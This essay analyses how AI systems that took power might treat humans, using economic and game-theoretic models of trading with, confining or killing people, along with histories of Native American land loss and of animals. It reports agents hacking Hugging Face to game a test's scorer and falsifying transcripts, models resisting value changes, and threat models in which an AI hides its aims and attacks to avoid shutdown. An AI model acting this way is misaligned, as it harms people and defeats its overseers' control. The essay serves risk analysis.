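*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) tested ten leading models on travel bookings in which the closest match to the customer's request always harmed animals. Choosing at random would have avoided harm roughly 65% of the time. Nine of the ten models did significantly worse, and GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 avoided harm only 19% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 was about level with chance. A model that looks only for the closest match will pick the bullfight, even if it has no dislike of animals. The study is only an analogy for how AIs might treat humans, and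 the models were arguably respecting the customer's wishes. But people on land that AI systems had a use for would be in much the same position as the animals if nobody had told the systems to consider them.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, describes what the agents seemed to be after. Ryan Greenblatt was one of the three people who examined the records at OpenAI's offices.

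The agents were taking a test of hacking skill. Many had a task that was impossible because of a fault in the test, and they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other began to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked. They were interested in Hugging Face because they expected to find clues there.

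This looks much more like indifference than hostility. The agents had nothing against the company, but they recognised that attacking it was outside their task and did it anyway. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, so they could evidently give something up for fellow agents, but they showed no such consideration for the company whose property they entered.

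The incident supports one part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, that an AI can harm people who are merely in the way of its goal. It is weaker evidence about what an AI that had every resource it wanted would do, because these agents were stuck and thought they had no honest way to succeed. The evidence is also less reliable because the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that were often unreliable, and because agents had falsified small parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

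### Once nobody could correct it

All these models worked for people who could retrain them or switch them off. An AI that cared about humans would behave well under those conditions, but so might one that behaved well only to avoid correction. After a takeover, the two could act very differently. Giving a model real, permanent power to test this would be unsafe, and a model might not believe that the power in a simulated test was real. Switching from a school essay to a video script changed what Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked above a human death, and gaining control of the Earth would be a far bigger change of setting.

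A more capable AI would also have more options. Today's models can get approval only from people, and people who dislike what a model does can stop using it. The approval-seeking AI in the example above would treat people well as long as it could not alter or simulate them. Its good behaviour during that time would be real, but would not reliably predict what it did later.

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were less willing to have their values changed. They treat this as a danger because it would make bad values harder to correct, but it could also preserve good ones. If an AI cared slightly about humans when it took power and resisted changes to its values, that care might last as long as the AI did.

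Competition could still remove any slight kindness AIs have toward humans. Christiano thinks the pressure against very slight kindness would be trivial, and he is right if kindness takes only resources. An AI that grew a billionth more slowly each year than an equal rival would take about 700 million years to fall to half the rival's size. The pressure is much stronger in the kind of race Greenblatt worries about, where kindness also takes time. An AI that paused to protect humans would fall behind its rivals, and it might have to decide whether to pause again the following year.

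## Whether rulers would gain by trading with, confining or killing humans

Training might never give AI rulers any kindness, or competition might remove it. They might still leave people alive, and even on good land, if that made the rulers richer or safer.

### Living under an AI that steals

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026), an economist at the University of Mississippi, imagines an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants human-owned zinc to make paperclips. While governments can still punish the AI, it buys the zinc rather than stealing it if people would lose less by punishing theft than by tolerating it. Thompson then supposes the AI is too strong to punish and asks whether it would take everything.

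He first supposes that several equally strong AIs control different regions, and that people can flee from one to another with part of their zinc production. If the local AI steals everything, it gets *S* this year, but people leave and it gets only *s* in each later year. If it takes a smaller share, which Thompson calls skimming, people stay and it gets *T* every year. Let *δ* be the value that the AI places today on one unit of zinc next year. It skims if

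*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

Suppose it could steal 100 units now and get 20 a year afterwards, or skim 40 a year. It would skim if *δ* is at least 0.75. When *δ* is 0.9, skimming is worth 400 units in total and stealing 280. At 0.5, skimming is worth 80 and stealing 120.

If people can't flee, because one AI dominates or the AIs work together, the same condition applies for a different reason. People who have lost everything make less zinc the next year, so a patient AI would tax them and leave enough to keep them working. Thompson takes this idea of an "encompassing interest", a ruler's stake in its subjects' output, from the economist Mancur Olson, who compared a bandit who settles in a village and taxes it with one who raids it and moves on. Thompson adds that a patient AI would limit pollution that harmed its taxpayers, and might bind itself to a fixed tax so that people dared to invest.

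By the same reasoning, Thompson expects a patient slave-owning AI to provide food, health care and education whenever these raised output enough. In the model, this incentive gives people some protection against being ruined but very little against being made miserable.

In his bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People respond by making only as much zinc as they need, which leaves almost nothing to steal. The AI can then pay in advance for zinc that people will make later, or ignore them and do something else. The zinc is worth *E* on delivery, ignoring people is worth *I*, and the AI gives the delivery date a weight of *β*. The AI pays in advance when *β* ≥ *I*/*E*. If *E* is 50 and *I* is 30, it pays when *β* is at least 0.6. A less patient AI ignores people, who stay poor but alive.

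Humans fare better in all three cases if the AIs are patient. Thompson thinks they probably would be, since software doesn't age. He also warns that training AIs to care only about the near future, which some researchers have proposed as a safety measure, could make a powerful AI more destructive.

### If the AI wants the land

All three cases assume that the AI wants something people make and that the land they live on has no other use. Suppose instead that the AI could clear people off the land and earn 50 units a year by building on it. Taxing them would bring in 40 a year, while clearing the land would bring in 100 at once and 50 a year after that. At a *δ* of 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and clearing 550. Clearing earns more in every year, so the AI would prefer it however patient it was.

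Taxpayers are therefore safe only where machines would earn less than the tax. On a plateau where machines could earn only 10 a year, an AI with a *δ* of at least two-thirds would leave people alone if they could still pay 40, though people on a bare plateau might well be unable to pay that much.

If an AI wants people's land, fleeing does not punish it, because they leave the land behind. People who flee also need another AI to take them in. Governments today compete for engineers and turn away refugees, and AIs would presumably be just as reluctant to admit people who made nothing they wanted.

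Payment in advance has a similar problem. Thompson bases this case on Peter Leeson's research on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. Those bandits wanted goods such as ivory and rubber, which local people could decide not to collect, but an AI that wanted a place to build would not need people to collect anything.

A ruler's stake in a group's prosperity can end even after lasting for generations. Medieval English kings protected Jewish moneylenders largely because they could tax them. By 1290 the kings had taxed them so heavily that there was little left to tax. That year Edward I expelled the Jews from England, and Parliament granted him a large tax on everyone else.

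Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people but might harm them as a side effect. He suggests that people could pay it to do less damage, as neighbours might pay a factory to pollute less. But this would require people to have something the AI wanted and could not simply take.

### Trade as an alternative to war

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Salib and Goldstein, mainly concerns AIs of roughly human ability, which might win a war against humanity but could also lose. Under present law, a company owns its AI and can delete or retrain it if it has the wrong goals. An AI that expects this has a reason to strike first, and humans who expect an attack have a reason to act even sooner.

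In their model, attacking means trying to disable the other side permanently. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | Each side gets 1,000 | AIs get 5,000, humans get 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs get 0, humans get 5,000 | Each side gets 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is therefore better for the AIs in both cases, and for humans too. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if both held back.

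A treaty against attacking wouldn't solve the problem, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be deleted would help much. Such a right benefits AIs only at humans' expense, so AIs would expect humans to withdraw it when it became inconvenient.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which they note corporations can already do. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. Courts can enforce deals of that size, and both sides gain from each one. In the model, every trade gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 trades, each side has just over 5,000, more than it could get from a surprise attack.

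This total counts a trade in the distant future as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein think that discounting the future would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but if the discount is steep enough, no number of trades is enough. If each trade is worth a fraction *δ* of the one before, then trading forever is worth 3/(1 − *δ*), which reaches 5,000 only if *δ* is at least 0.9994. The argument therefore needs many trades and an AI that discounts very little from one trade to the next. An AI that traded once a day could discount the future by almost 20% a year and still prefer peace, but one that traded once a year could discount it by no more than 0.06%.

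Even then, trade does not guarantee peace. If one side expects an attack, it still does better to attack, since it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Salib and Goldstein think giving AIs legal rights would help by showing that humans intended to trade.

They also cite evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less Hindu-Muslim violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These results support the idea that trade makes people less willing to fight, but they are weaker evidence about what happens when one side no longer needs anything the other sells.

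### When workers need more than they produce

Salib and Goldstein use the idea of comparative advantage to argue that an AI could have reason to hire people even if it did everything better than they did. They give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300 to do it, because she can earn $500 from legal work in that time. Likewise, an AI whose goal was to find prime numbers might pay people to look after its computers so that it could use all its computing power on primes.

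This could continue however capable the AI became, but only if workers did not use up whatever the AI was short of. People don't need AI chips to live, so an AI short of chips might hire them. But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would do better to seize the power supply and let humans starve. They add that a very capable AI might end the shortage, for example by building fusion reactors.

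Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a wage a person can live on. If software could do the tax return for $1, the accountant could still compete by charging less than $1, but she couldn't feed herself on that.

By the earlier estimates of farmland and solar power, a plant-based diet for one worker takes about an eighth of a hectare, where solar panels could produce about 62 megawatt-hours a year. That is 31 kilowatt-hours per hour worked, assuming 2,000 working hours a year. Making the food in factories from electricity would take only about 2.2 kilowatt-hours per hour worked. Both figures are rough and cover only food, so housing, children and old age would add to them.

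An AI short of energy would hire the person only if a robot needed more energy than that to do the same work, including the energy to build the robot and run its computers. At $50 a megawatt-hour, growing the worker's food would mean giving up about $1.55 of electricity for each hour worked, which is very cheap by today's standards, so human work might remain worth buying for some time after AIs could do it better. At $500 a megawatt-hour, the figure would be over $15.

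Fusion reactors would help less on Earth than Salib and Goldstein suggest, because their heat would bring the planet closer to being too hot for humans. Human workers would have to be extraordinarily useful to make up for the industry the AI gave up to keep the planet cool enough for them. Once industry had moved into space, the AI would give up less by keeping Earth cool, but there would also be less work left on Earth.

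Salib and Goldstein also suggest that people might stay better than machines at some odd set of tasks, perhaps ones that need delicate hands, or that AIs trained on human writing might prefer that humans did certain jobs. The second possibility depends on AIs' preferences, so it is closer to the hope that AIs will care slightly about humans than to an argument about productivity.

In the AI Impacts essay about ants, Katja Grace emphasises a different obstacle to trade, the inability to communicate. People can't explain a job to ants, or even warn them to leave before a digger arrives. AIs could talk to people, though Grace accepts that people would at some point be less useful to AIs than talking ants would be to humans.

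Communication could still help people who had nothing to sell. An AI that wanted a valley could order them to leave and tell them where they could live instead. If they believed the offer, many would go, and the AI would avoid a fight.

### How much of a threat people would be

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* explains why an AI might prefer not to have people around at all.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) start from an AI that wants to go on existing, and so has to make sure that nobody can switch it off. It would first try to stop depending on people for electricity and hardware. Killing everyone would then be the surest way to prevent them from disabling it.

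Until robots could mine, build and repair, the AI would need people, and it might make deals with them or hide its aims. Bengio and colleagues expect such deals to last only until the AI could be confident of winning. They add that an AI that knew a new version was about to replace it might act before then.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out when an attack would be worthwhile. The AI gets one unit of reward in each period while it is running. In each period there is a probability *p* that humans shut it down, and *γ* is the weight it gives to the next period. It can end human control permanently, but this uses up one period and some further amount of reward. It attacks if that further amount is less than

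*C** = *γ*/(1 − *γ*) − 1/(1 − *γ*(1 − *p*))

The first part of the formula is what the AI expects to get after taking control, and the second is what it expects if it leaves humans in charge.

| Weight on the next period (*γ*) | Chance of shutdown per period (*p*) | Most the AI would give up to take control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 48.75 periods of reward |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | About 8 periods |
| 0.99 | 0.01% | Nothing, since even a free attack would lose it reward |
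| 0.9999 | 0.01% | About 5,000 periods |

An AI with a fixed level of patience has no reason to attack once people are harmless enough, but a much more patient AI would make a huge sacrifice to remove the same tiny danger. Patience protects people in Thompson's model because they are a source of income, but it makes the AI more likely to attack in Saklakov's model because people there are only a risk.

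Real humans might both add to an AI's reward and be able to shut it down. Suppose they raised its reward by a tenth for as long as it left them in charge. With a discount factor *γ* of 0.99 and a 0.1% chance of shutdown each period, the AI would prefer peace even if attacking lost it only one period's reward. If the chance of shutdown were 1%, people would have to raise its reward by about 97% for it to prefer peace.

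Saklakov assumes that an attack always succeeds, which makes attacking look more attractive than it would be for a weak AI. The model also counts an attack as successful once humans can no longer shut the AI down, even if the AI kills no one.

As an AI became stronger, people would become less dangerous to it, because it could keep copies in many places, run its own power stations and eventually spread to other planets. The main remaining danger would be the one Soares describes, that people might build a rival AI. But a stronger AI would also need fewer resources to attack people, so greater strength would not always make it more peaceful.

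Greater AI strength would also reduce what people could get by bargaining. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that destroys 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both gain if they keep the peace and share the 20% that war would destroy. If the AI had a 99% chance of winning, it could expect 79.2% from fighting and humans only 0.8%. Peace would still save the 20%, but an AI that bargained hard could offer humans barely more than 0.8%. That share of the world's land would be about the size of South Africa.

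Even that bargain depends on war being destructive. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI might be so powerful that it could win a war without losing anything and had no use for trade. In that case, they write, humans would die whether or not AIs had legal rights.

### Guarding people or killing them

An AI that feared people might not need to kill them. It could disarm them, watch them, stop them from building AI, or limit their numbers and where they lived.

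A ban on building AI would probably be the easiest of these to enforce. Advanced chips come from a small number of huge factories, and one Dutch company makes the most important machines in them. An AI could close those factories and collect people's existing computers while leaving tractors, hospitals and simple electronics alone. People would still know how chips work, but rebuilding the industry in secret would be extremely hard. Disarmament would be harder to check, since a laboratory that could make a dangerous virus can be quite small.

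Watching everyone would take a tiny share of a Dyson swarm's energy. If watching one person took 100 watts of computing, watching eight billion people would take 800 gigawatts. That is about 4% of the power humanity uses today, but only about two parts in a million billion of the Sun's output.

Keeping people in one place would make them easier to watch. A circular reserve of a million square kilometres has a border of about 3,500 kilometres. Splitting the same area into a hundred equal circles would raise the total border to about 35,000 kilometres. Rulers might therefore choose one large reserve if they worried mainly about escapes, but they might prefer many small ones if they feared an organised revolt.

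The rulers might also confine humans to bad land for security. An island or an open desert is easier to guard than a forest full of useful minerals. If the land could not feed its inhabitants, the rulers could supply food and cut it off after any trouble. People could therefore end up on marginal land even if the rulers had no particular use for the good land.

Limiting births would reduce the work of guarding humans without requiring the rulers to kill anyone. If each generation were half the size of the one before, eight billion people would become fewer than eight million in ten generations. The rulers could then keep a small population or let it die out.

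To compare guarding with killing, suppose killing everyone would use 30 units of resources once, while guarding them would use 1 unit in the first year. The table gives the total value today of the resources used.

| How much the AI discounts the future | Guarding, if it always takes 1 unit a year | Guarding, if it takes 10% less each year | Killing everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | About 100 | About 9 | 30 |
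| 5% a year | About 20 | About 7 | 30 |

Killing humans uses fewer resources than confining them to a reserve only if the AI is patient and never gets better at guarding. Better machines would probably reduce the work of guarding over time, which favours the reserve.

But the AI would also have to count the land and the remaining danger. If the reserve took up land worth 3 units a year to the AI, keeping people would take 4 units in the first year instead of 1. If the prisoners had a one-in-a-million chance each year of destroying the AI, an AI with a million units to lose would also lose an average of 1 unit a year. These additions could easily make keeping people worse for the AI than killing them. They would matter least if the land were poor and the people had no way of making computers or weapons.

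Killing humans would also be dangerous for the AI, because people who expect to die have no reason to surrender and might destroy whatever it wanted. Salib and Goldstein recall retreating armies that burned their own crops, and suggest that humans could build a "dead hand" system to destroy resources valuable to AIs after a takeover. Offering people a reserve might avoid that, but once they had given up their weapons, they couldn't make the AI keep its promise.

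Killing people is irreversible and can be put off, so an AI that thinks they might one day be useful, perhaps in a trade with aliens, has a reason to wait. Confining people therefore looks better than a war of extermination for a strong AI that can guard them with few resources and has little use for the land they would occupy. Killing them looks better for an AI that has only just won, still fears a counterattack and badly needs the land.

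### People who command the machines

A few people who controlled obedient AIs would face many of the same choices. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays from 2025, that such people would lose their reasons to invest in everyone else. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they compare AI to oil. They expect companies to replace junior staff first and then work upwards, until most people have no bargaining power.

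Drago and Laine don't think this is inevitable. They want governments to guard against AI disasters without concentrating power, companies to build AI that makes workers more useful instead of replacing them, and countries to strengthen their democracies before people lose their economic importance.

The comparison with oil is open to dispute. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over many decades and reported in 2011 that growing income from oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. If they are right, rulers with an independent income do not always turn against their citizens. But unlike rulers with obedient AIs, those rulers still needed people to serve as soldiers and officials.

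A stronger reason for hope is that human rulers would have motives besides profit. Most have families and friends, and many want admiration from people who are free to withhold it. Supporting everyone could also take only a small share of output if the economy grew large enough. The world now produces roughly $115 trillion of goods and services a year. If machines increased that a hundredfold, giving eight billion people $20,000 each a year would take about 1.4% of it.

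Rich countries spend around 0.3% of their national income on foreign aid. The same share of that larger economy would give everyone about $4,300 a year, which is more than many people live on today. Whether that would be enough to live on would depend on the price of food and land at the time. Some rulers would also give less, or nothing, to people they disliked.

Human rulers would want different land than machines would. They might take beaches, lakes and old city centres, and leave the sunny deserts to their factories. Their private estates would displace few people, since a thousand rulers with 100,000 hectares each would hold less than 1% of the world's land. How they used their machines would be the larger danger. If rival governments needed ever more industry to defend themselves from each other, they might clear people off good land even if they didn't want it for their own enjoyment.

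Restricting everyone else would protect such rulers from revolt and from anyone who might build a competing AI. Even if they were generous in every other way, they would probably want to prevent other people from having powerful AI.

They would also lose some protection from the machines. Bengio and colleagues point out that an AI can gain power more easily where power is concentrated, because it only has to influence the leaders. It could offer a dictator new technology or an advantage over his enemies in exchange for more data centres and robots. In a country with independent courts, journalists and engineers, somebody might notice what the AI was doing and stop it. A ruler would therefore have a selfish reason to let other people keep some power if he doubted his machines, but to take it away if he feared a revolt more.

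## What happened to peoples and animals whose land others wanted

*Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026), an essay the economist James Miller wrote with a lot of help from AI, collects historical parallels for thirteen ways in which a superintelligence could go wrong. One parallel is the British colonisation of Australia, where settlers with better technology and organisation met small, scattered Aboriginal communities. The settlers took the land, changed its ecosystems and paid almost no attention to what Aboriginal people valued. Miller thinks a superintelligence could gradually take over resources and institutions in the same way, until human interests counted for as little as Aboriginal interests did in the British Empire.

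In another of his examples, the displaced people ended up on poorer land. After the Roman legions left Britain, local rulers hired Saxon and other Germanic warriors and settled them on good land in the east. When the pay faltered, the warriors seized much of the lowlands and drove many of the native elite into Wales and Cornwall, or across the sea to Brittany. Historians still argue about how much of this happened by force.

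Miller's list shows that such things can happen, but not how often. One commenter objected that he had left out the many cases in which societies and living things defend themselves successfully, and Miller agreed that including them would have strengthened the essay. Another commenter traced one of his examples, a Soviet factory that made huge, useless nails to meet its quota, to a 1954 cartoon. A single well-documented case is a better guide than Miller's list to what the losers keep.

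### How much land Native Americans kept

*Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (Farrell, Burow and colleagues, 2021) compares the land that Native nations once held in what is now the contiguous United States with the land they hold today. It draws on treaties, court records, government archives and the tribes' own publications.

Tribes once had a documented presence on about 7 million square kilometres. Their recognised land now covers about 427,000, a fall of 93.9%. Many tribes had shared the same areas, so Farrell and colleagues also counted shared land once for each tribe, and that total fell by 98.9%. About 42% of the tribes have no land today that the federal government or a state recognises. Those that still have land hold an average of 2.6% of their former area, and the median is 0.4%.

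These figures are approximate. Farrell and colleagues counted a whole modern county as a tribe's historical land if the tribe had territory anywhere in it, which overstates the loss. Gaps in the records probably led them to understate it. The loss would still be large after correcting for both problems.

They also compared the quality of the land.

| | Present-day tribal land compared with historical land |
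|---|---|
| Days above 38°C | Nearly two more a year |
| Rain and snow | About 23% less |
| Drought | Less severe on average, but worse for 36% of tribes |
| Wildfire hazard | About the same on average, but higher for 48% of tribes |
| Oil and gas underground | 19% less likely |
| Terrain | 21% lower and 29% less rugged |

American officials tended to move tribes to land they thought less desirable. The heat, dryness and lack of oil fit that account, but the land was also lower and flatter, which usually makes it easier to farm. Farrell and colleagues point out that many tribes' historical lands included high mountains, which the federal government now owns. Native people ended up with very little land, which was hotter and drier on average but not simply the worst.

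Officials and settlers also misjudged which land would stay poor. In the 1870s the Osage bought rocky hills in what is now Oklahoma, partly because they expected white farmers not to want them. The hills turned out to hold a great deal of oil. By the 1920s the Osage were among the richest people in the world. Courts had put white guardians in charge of many of their fortunes, and at least two dozen Osage had been murdered, often for their shares of the oil money.

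### Land lost through private ownership

Tribes lost much of their remaining land by legal means. The General Allotment Act of 1887 (the Dawes Act) let the government divide reservations into private plots, usually of 40, 80 or 160 acres. The government gave these plots to individual Native people, declared the rest of the land "surplus" and offered it for sale.

The National Library of Medicine's *1887*, part of a timeline of Native history, puts the loss by 1934 at more than 86 million acres, almost the area of Germany and over 60% of the land that Native people still had. FEMA's *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)*, from the US disaster agency, gives a loss of 90 million acres, from 138 million to 48 million. EBSCO, a publisher of reference works, reports that 52 million acres were left, not 48 million, which accounts for the difference. It also reports that 60 million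 of the lost acres were "surplus" land that the government disposed of itself.

Most of the other losses came from the private plots. At first the government held each plot in trust for 25 years, so the owner could not sell it. In 1906 Congress allowed officials to end the trust early for owners they judged competent. Those owners could then sell, but they also had to pay property tax, which many could not afford. Some plots were too small or had soil too poor to support a family, and white buyers sometimes used threats or fraud.

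Many supporters of the Act hoped that private title would protect Native people from losing more land, according to Perlego's *Dawes Act*. Others wanted to speed up the loss, which is what happened. The Act was also supposed to encourage Native farming, but Native farming declined.

Allotment is the closest precedent for the slow displacement that Kulveit and colleagues fear. It also shows how two of the safeguards in earlier sections can fail. Individual ownership made the land easier to lose, because a buyer could deal with one poor family at a time instead of a whole tribe. The ban on sales worked only until Congress relaxed it.

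### A reserve that lasted nine years

The history of the Black Hills, in what is now South Dakota, is a good test of whether the strong will keep a promise to leave land alone. The U.S. Supreme Court recounted that history in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980).

In 1868, after the Sioux fought a war against the US Army to keep settlers out, the United States signed the Treaty of Fort Laramie. It set aside the Great Sioux Reservation, including the Black Hills, for the "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation" of the Sioux. Under the treaty, nobody could take any of this land unless three-quarters of the adult Sioux men signed.

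The treaty brought several fairly peaceful years. In 1874, an army expedition under George Armstrong Custer confirmed there was gold in the hills. Newspapers spread the story and prospectors set out. At first the army threatened them with force, and sometimes used it, to keep them off the reservation. In November 1875, President Grant decided that the army should stop resisting the miners and that the order should stay confidential.

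The government had meanwhile offered $6 million for the land, or $400,000 a year in rent, but the Sioux knew about the gold and wanted at least $70 million. That winter officials ordered Sioux hunters back to the reservation by a date that the weather made impossible to meet, and then treated them as hostile. The Sioux beat Custer at the Little Bighorn in June 1876 but soon lost the war. The army took the weapons and horses of those who surrendered, which left them dependent on government food.

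In August 1876 Congress decided to stop funding food for the Sioux unless they gave up the Black Hills. Only about 10% of the Sioux men signed the new agreement, but Congress made it law in February 1877, less than nine years after the Treaty of Fort Laramie. According to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, the United States took about 7 million acres.

The treaty held while the government had more reason to spare the Sioux than to remove them, because their land seemed to be worth little and fighting them took a lot of soldiers. Gold raised the value of the land, and the loss of horses, weapons and food made resistance nearly impossible. At first the government didn't have to invade, because it could let miners in by no longer guarding the border. An AI that had promised people a territory could break the promise just as quietly, by no longer stopping other AIs from using the land.

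The Sioux tried for decades to sue over the Black Hills before Congress let them in 1920. They lost in 1942, then tried again after Congress created a special commission for such claims in 1946. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that the government had taken the hills without fair payment and owed $17.1 million, their value in 1877, plus interest.

The U.S. Court of Claims' *Sioux Nation of Indians* (1979) set the interest at 5% a year on the original sum. With a smaller amount for stolen gold, that came to about $106 million by 1980. Compound interest would have brought the total to more than $2.6 billion. The Sioux refused the money because they want the land. Weaver, in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*, writes that the unclaimed award has grown to more than $2 billion, although the Sioux are among the poorest people in the country.

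So the law did eventually recognise the wrong, but it took 103 years and did not return the hills.

### An old boundary that still had legal force

The United States negotiated nearly 400 treaties with Native nations between 1778 and 1871 and regularly broke them, according to The Outdoor Journal's *Supreme Court Upholds American Indian Treaty Promises*. Some of the promises still remained law.

In the 1830s the US government forced the Creek Nation out of Georgia and Alabama and promised it permanent land in the West. An 1856 treaty added that no part of this land would ever become part of a state. Oklahoma became a state in 1907 with the Creek land inside it, and by then allotment had divided the reservation into private plots. Almost everyone assumed that the reservation no longer existed.

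In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Creek reservation still existed. Jimcy McGirt, a member of the Seminole Nation, had argued that Oklahoma had no right to try him for a serious crime committed on Creek land. Five of the nine judges agreed, because Congress had never passed a law ending the reservation. "If Congress wishes to withdraw its promises, it must say so," they wrote, as quoted by Courthouse News. They added that breaking the law for a long time does not change it.

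According to SCOTUSblog, the government had made similar promises to four other nations it removed from the Southeast. Oklahoma's courts soon recognised their reservations too. The five reservations together cover about 19 million acres, most of the eastern half of the state.

The ruling is evidence that an old promise can bind a stronger party. The judges ruled for the Creek Nation because they took their own law seriously, not because they needed its labour or friendship. Assadi gives a similar reason for thinking that AIs might respect human property.

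But the ruling required little of the people who had taken the land. It mainly decided which courts could try Native people for crimes, and homeowners in Tulsa, much of which lies inside the Creek boundary, kept their houses. Congress can still end the reservation. In 2022, after one of the five judges had died, the Court let Oklahoma prosecute non-Native people for crimes against Native people on such land. In the Black Hills case, which was about ownership of valuable land, the Court awarded only money.

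Poor land has sometimes protected people long enough to matter. In the 1880s Britain took control of Bechuanaland, which is mostly desert, largely to keep a road open to the north. It governed the country with very few officials and left most of the land to its inhabitants. In 1895 three of their chiefs travelled to London and persuaded the government not to hand them over to Cecil Rhodes's company. The country became independent as Botswana in 1966, and prospectors found its first great diamond field the next year. Botswana kept most of the diamond income. If prospectors had found the diamonds in 1890, the inhabitants might well have lost the land, as the Lakota lost the Black Hills after gold was found there.

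### Horses, gorillas and orangutans

Animals can't sign treaties, so they depend entirely on what people want from them, feel about them and write into law. All three have affected American horses.

Around 1915 American farms had about 26 million horses and mules, and growing their feed took up roughly a quarter of the country's harvested cropland. Then farmers bought tractors, and cars and lorries replaced horses in towns. By 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules were left on farms. Owners sent many to slaughter, but numbers fell mainly because breeders stopped replacing them. Farmers planted other crops on the land that had grown the animals' feed.

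The American Horse Council, an industry group, estimated in 2023 that the country had about 6.6 million horses. The count includes horses that don't live on farms, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Most of these horses are for riding, shows and racing, which supports Soares's remark that horses survived the end of their usefulness because some people like having them around. People keep several million horses because they like them, but the number depends on how many people can afford one.

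Law protects a much smaller group, the wild horses and donkeys on federal land. Congress passed an act to protect them in 1971, after a long public campaign. About 73,000 now live on roughly 26 million acres of marginal land, mostly dry western range that few farmers would want to plough, and many share it with cattle. The government thinks the range can support only about 25,500, so it rounds up animals and keeps more than 60,000 in corrals and rented pastures.

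Mountain gorillas have all three kinds of protection. In 1981 researchers counted about 250 in the Virunga volcanoes of central Africa, where farmers had cleared forest and poachers had set traps. Rwanda had recently turned over about 100 square kilometres of its gorilla park to growing pyrethrum, a flower used in insecticide. Since then, armed rangers have guarded the forest, vets have treated injured gorillas, and tourists have paid for visits, which now start at $1,500 an hour in Rwanda. There are now more than 1,000 mountain gorillas, including those in a second forest in Uganda. But the two forests cover only about 800 square kilometres, and farms come up to their edges.

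The Tapanuli orangutan of Sumatra has fared worse. Erik Meijaard and colleagues estimated in 2021 that it occupied about 2.5% of the area where it may have lived in the 1890s. They argued that farming and hunting had driven it from the lowlands into hills that are probably worse habitat. Fewer than 800 remain. Indonesian law forbids killing them, but companies have built a gold mine and begun a hydroelectric dam in or beside their forest. People who admire great apes have so far kept both populations from dying out, but they have not given them back the better land.

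Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), tried to quantify such precedents. He looked at what happens to other species when a far more capable one appears, including the large animals that died out soon after humans arrived. His estimates of the share of species driven to extinction within fifty years ranged from none to 67%, with a weighted average of about 7%. He then combined this comparison with others, such as past inventions and the power of governments. Depending on how he combined them, the average estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 was between 0.03% and 4%, and the average estimate of the share of today's human resources that AI would control was between 16% and 26%.

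Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough. The results depend heavily on which comparisons he includes and how he weights them, and they become more worrying as he gives more weight to humans' effect on animals. But the gap between his two results fits the history of Native Americans and gorillas, who lost most of their land but survived. A commenter on *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* warns against taking comfort from this, because no earlier species could have threatened all carbon-based life, whereas a superintelligence might, for example by removing the oxygen from the air.

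### How far the comparison holds

That warning points to perhaps the biggest difference between settlers and machines, which is that machines would not need air or food. Settlers breathed the same air and ate much the same food as the people they displaced, so whatever they did to a continent, they left it fit for humans. A reservation in the desert was hard to live on, but the settlers nearby would not have tolerated a climate that killed everyone. Humans displaced by machines would lack that protection, which would leave them much worse off than the Sioux.

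Humans might be better off in another respect. Settlers wanted the valleys and rivers that Native people were already using, because both needed food. Since machines don't need food, they might fill the deserts or move into space first.

AI industry would need land for factories, computers and power plants, whatever goal it served, even if an AI would not want land for its own sake. Some people object that the whole comparison fails because conquest came from competition for scarce land, while AI has no desire for territory and no goals except the ones people give it. But railway companies also needed land as a means to something else, both to lay track on and to sell to pay for the track. Between 1850 and 1871, Congress granted them about 130 million acres, much of it in Native territory. Miller gives the example of the British East India Company, which set out to trade and ended up with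 its own army, taxes and courts in much of India. AI agents also don't always stay within the task people set, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

Disease is another difference, and it mostly favours humans, because machines don't carry germs that infect people. Smallpox, measles and other infections killed a very large part of the Native population of the Americas, often before many settlers had arrived. In Australia, smallpox may have killed half the Aboriginal people around Sydney little more than a year after the first British ships landed. The survivors faced the newcomers after their families and governments had broken down. Disease would not have weakened people in this way before they faced machines, though an AI could deliberately make one.

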